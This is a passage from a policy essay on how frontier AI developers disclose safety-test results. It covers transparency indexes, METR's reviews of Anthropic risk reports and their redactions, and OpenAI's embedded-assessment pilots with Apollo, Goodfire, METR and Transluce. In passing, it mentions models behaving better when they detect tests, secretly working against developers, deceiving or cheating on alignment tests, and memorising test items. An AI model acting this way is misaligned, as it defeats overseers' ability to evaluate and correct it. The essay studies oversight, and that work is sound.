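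The index also gives credit for disclosure even when the practice disclosed is poor. For example, under the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer can earn the point for a question about how its data workers are paid and protected by disclosing that it doesn't know.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, graded the companies in each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual grades confidential.

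| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

The Future of Life Institute gave all three companies better grades for sharing information than for assessing risk. But the information-sharing grade is a poor guide to whether they publish their test results, because it covers much else. For example, the institute praised Anthropic's transparency partly because the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models.

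eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. They also can't account for a test that a company ran and never mentioned.

### What reviewers with private access have disputed

METR has used unpublished evidence to review several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In two reviews from early 2026, it agreed with the company's conclusion but criticized the argument for it.

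In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful goals and behavior, was sensitive enough. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, and METR noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because customers had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model.

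METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on an internal survey about how the model was used. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider without the underlying answers would have had trouble catching that error.

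METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the evidence published with it did not establish it. A checklist would have credited the company for both the survey and the conclusion.

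In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, instead of only reviewing the company's own argument. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

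The dispute over Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why the private text matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

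A doubling could have put Anthropic's models over its threshold for automated research. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the determination was.

Even a heavily redacted assessment can help outsiders reach their own view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

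### Are the reasons for withholding good ones?

Companies have the strongest case for withholding details that could help someone cause harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information "useful to malicious actors" as one reason the company cannot publish everything. Prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen clearly belong in this category, but the number of questions in the test and the model's score usually don't. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think made this distinction.

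A score can occasionally be sensitive too. If a company discloses that a model on sale is unusually good at a particular step in making a weapon, it may attract people who want help with that step. But the company could report a combined score for several steps, or delay publishing the score until its protections are working. If it can't safely disclose even the general level of danger, it has a reason to reconsider selling the model.

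Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding, although companies do have some worth protecting. Anthropic cited details of its computing power and training as examples. It said the redactions in METR's autumn assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since a company worried about a dangerous race has good reason not to speed up its rivals.

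Outside reviewers have sometimes agreed with Anthropic's redactions. METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report justified on balance. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) considered the redactions' scope, the reasons given, how they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and how material they were. By those criteria, withholding a training recipe is easy to defend, but it is much harder to see how a competitor could have used Anthropic's admission that its speedup might exceed a factor of two.

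Tests can also lose their value once people know them. If Heron 2's maker published all 20 networks with solutions, Heron 3 might learn them in training and breach all 20 from memory. OpenAI built its second hacking test for Astra for this reason. This is a problem for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a point for publishing code and prompts even when a careful company might have good reason to withhold them.

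A company can keep its test questions secret and still publish the score, the number of attempts, the tools it allowed, and a few retired questions. It can also give the questions still in use to a reviewer. Keeping questions secret does not justify omitting their overlap with the training data, because a company can report that it found answers to three questions in that data without printing the questions.

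Publishing also takes time, because a public report must be checked and redacted. A company that delays a launch until the report is ready may lose customers to a faster competitor. A strict deadline could lead to worse tests if staff cut them short to finish the report. However, a company can publish the results it has and list the unfinished work, as Google did with Deep Think. California already requires at least a summary by release.

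The most difficult objection is that testers may leave out their doubts, or discuss them only in person, if they know the public will read everything they write. GovAI described a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic said it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to add expensive protections or even pause. Publishing every internal report could put similar pressure on the people who write them.

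This is a good argument against publishing raw drafts and disagreements attributed to named people, but not against publishing a short account of the main disagreement. Heron 2's maker could write, without naming anyone, that two of its testers thought the model had crossed the threshold, and explain why they thought so. Readers would learn how close the decision was, and the testers could still write frankly to their managers.

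Confidentiality doesn't guarantee candor either. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", according to a Digital Market Reports article that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism doesn't show that any particular report was wrong. But he knew far better than outside readers how OpenAI produced the reports, and the company's reply gave those readers nothing they could use to judge his criticism.

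### Anthropic's rule on external review

External review can answer several of these objections. A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can study hazardous details, trade secrets and live test questions, then tell the public whether the company's conclusion is sound. The public still has to trust the reviewer, so it matters who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer can see, and who controls the final text.

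Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

According to GovAI's account of version 3.0, a model is "highly capable" if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic decides whether its redactions are significant. If it decides they are, the reviewer must assess whether they materially change the report's conclusions.

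This leaves large gaps. Suppose Heron 2's maker adopts the rule. If Heron 2 is good at hacking but could not do the work of a top research team, the company can publish a report with half its pages blacked out, and the rule requires no review. If Heron 2 could do that work and the company publishes the full report, the rule still requires no review, even if the reasoning is poor. METR's criticism of the survey about Opus 4.6 was about reasoning rather than redactions.

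The Trust could close these gaps by routinely asking for reviews. Mowshowitz noted that it had not asked for one of the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time. Anthropic therefore arranged METR's reviews of that report voluntarily. Anthropic had argued that broader mandatory review wasn't yet feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. GovAI replied that a commitment to hire such organizations would help create them, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" until then.

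Anthropic has since gone beyond its rule. On October 15, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had started talks with other organizations. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

The terms of review have improved too. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw without the public being told. It could also redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, though it redacted nothing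 and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

A right to describe redactions is valuable because a company that redacts something then risks bad publicity. Anthropic was able to remove METR's evidence, but journalists then wrote about the removal. Under the pilot's terms, the public might never have known about it.

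### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On September 12, 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. On November 16, the company announced a more limited program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organizations will study specific questions, mostly about models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can see |
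|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything its tests and monitors missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its behavior, and monitoring records for that run |
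| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

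Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

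Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings. It also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined.

Transluce faces a stricter limit. It can investigate a model used only by OpenAI's staff but cannot publish results about it. It will instead send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public therefore won't know if Transluce discovers that a test fails badly on such a model.

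Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee. It cannot appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation. Its main leverage is the right to tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work, and noted that The Information had reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

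Critics objected that the program fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because they "tell you what you're missing".

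OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce wrote that its current access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

The restriction on conversations is the hardest to defend. An employee who thinks a test was badly designed may not want OpenAI to know that they contacted an assessor. OpenAI could protect its secrets without learning who spoke to assessors, by having assessors sign confidentiality agreements and by reviewing what they publish.

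OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding that OpenAI misjudged a model's abilities, because customers may need to know that before OpenAI fixes it.

The pilots had produced no published findings when Mowshowitz wrote about them in late November. They also focus on whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, not on every danger in its framework. None of the four assessors is primarily checking whether OpenAI properly tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

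### Proposals for a tighter link

The most developed proposal would make these pilots permanent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) recommends that developers host outside assessors continuously. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months and have clear ways to escalate concerns. They would first assess the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions, and the alignment of the company's models.

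Giving outsiders secure workspaces, computing power and senior staff's time would be expensive for developers, and few organizations have the necessary expertise. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it makes a mistake, there may be nobody else with enough access to correct it. The reports also might not include the results of every triggered evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute's recommendations for OpenAI are narrower. It wants the company to assess the risks of internal use before many staff start using a model, and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has since added safety reviews before staff can use a model. Notifying authorities would take little extra work, since the company already has to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the public might still learn nothing.

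A cheaper reform would be a dated public list of every event that triggered an evaluation, or that led staff to decide whether one was needed. None of the three developers promises this in its framework. For Heron's maker, part of the list might look like this:

| Date | Event | Decision | Results due within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Engineers start using Heron 3 | Full evaluation | June 1 |
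| March 20 | Heron 2.1, a minor update, is ready | No evaluation, because benchmark scores rose by less than 1% | None |
| April 14 | Engineers switch to a retrained Heron 3 | Light evaluation for cyberattacks | July 13 |

The list would let anyone see when a result was missing. On June 2, for example, readers could see that the results for Heron 3 were late, without having to guess whether the company had skipped the tests. An outside reviewer could also compare the list with the company's records to check that it was complete.

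Publishing the list would have some drawbacks. The dates would reveal when a company has a new model, which competitors and investors would like to know. The company could use code names, as Anthropic did with "Model 2", or publish each entry a month late. Staff might also avoid labeling something a trigger to keep the list short, so the list should include ordinary events, such as the first day of staff use, and not just those the company considers significant.

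The March 20 entry may be the most useful line in the table, because a decision not to test normally leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Google has already disclosed one such decision, for Gemini 3 Pro. Routinely disclosing these decisions would take a sentence or two per model, but a company that updates its models every week could produce dozens of nearly identical entries. It could combine small updates into one monthly entry, as long as it also reported their total effect on benchmark scores.

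Fixed deadlines would be more burdensome. Wan and colleagues give a point for publishing risk evaluations when a model is released, but an internal model may never be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. That is a good reason to count the deadline from when staff first use a model.

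Anthropic's 42-day wait to publish the Claude Mythos Preview system card would have met a 90-day deadline but missed a 30-day one. A short deadline would inform people sooner, but could force a company to describe a model's hacking abilities before repairing the flaws the model found. A 90-day deadline would allow more time for repairs, but the company's engineers could use a dangerous model for three months before the public saw any results.

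One compromise is to require companies to publish the date and type of test almost immediately, the main results within 90 days, and an explanation for any extension. Companies would have to write reports on some models that they later abandoned, which would take staff away from other safety work. To reduce the number of these reports, the deadline could apply only to models that employees use for real work, not to every experimental version that a research team trains and deletes.
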